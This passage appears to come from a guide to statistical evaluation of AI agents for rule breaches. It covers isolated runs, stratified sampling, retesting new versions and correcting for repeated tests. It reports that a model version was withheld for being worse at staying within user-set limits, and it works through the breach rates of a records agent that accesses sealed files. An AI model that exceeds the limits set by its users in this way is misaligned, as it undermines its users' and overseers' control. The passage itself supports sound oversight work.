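If the agents will work in groups, developers should test whole groups of the intended size and count each group as one independent unit. If the agents will work alone, each run needs its own environment, and developers need to check that the runs are isolated, since closing one channel between runs may leave another open.

Runs can be correlated even when agents cannot communicate. Broadwater notes that temporary conditions on the provider's servers can affect many answers at once, which makes intervals that assume independent runs too narrow. Spreading each task's runs over several days reduces the problem, and comparing breach rates across days can reveal it.

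### Changing requests and new versions

A change in the mix of requests can also change the breach rate, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the records agent breaches in 1 percent of ordinary requests and in 13 percent of requests for sealed files. If requests for sealed files make up a tenth of the total, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.13, or 2.2 percent. If their share grows to three tenths, the rate is 4.6 percent and the agent violates the requirement.

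Developers can prepare for this by *stratifying* the tasks: dividing them into groups, sampling each group separately and weighting the results by how common each group is in use. When the mix changes, they can recalculate the overall rate without new runs if the rate within each group has stayed the same. Stratifying also lets them sample a rare but risky group more heavily. They must then apply the weights, because a plain average over a test suite with equal numbers of both kinds of task would give 7 percent.

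A new model version requires new runs because a more capable version is not necessarily safer. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations over time even for an unchanged agent, because the tools and data around it change.

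It is best to compare versions on the same tasks, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel out. For the banking tasks in Thinkingbox, Milletarì and Kundu give standard errors of 0.030 and 0.034 for the two versions' averages, but only 0.012 for the difference between them. An error that small probably covers only the variation between runs on these 104 tasks, because the difference varied widely from task to task. The average rose by 0.145, but the observed success rate fell on 28 tasks.

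Retesting also gives a bad agent more chances to pass. If developers submit 12 versions that all violate the requirement, and each independent test has a 0.05 probability of wrongly accepting a version, the chance that at least one passes is 46 percent. The developers can keep this chance below 5 percent by dividing the 0.05 equally among the 12 planned tests. Each version would then need 180 clean runs instead of 99 to rule out a breach rate of 0.03.
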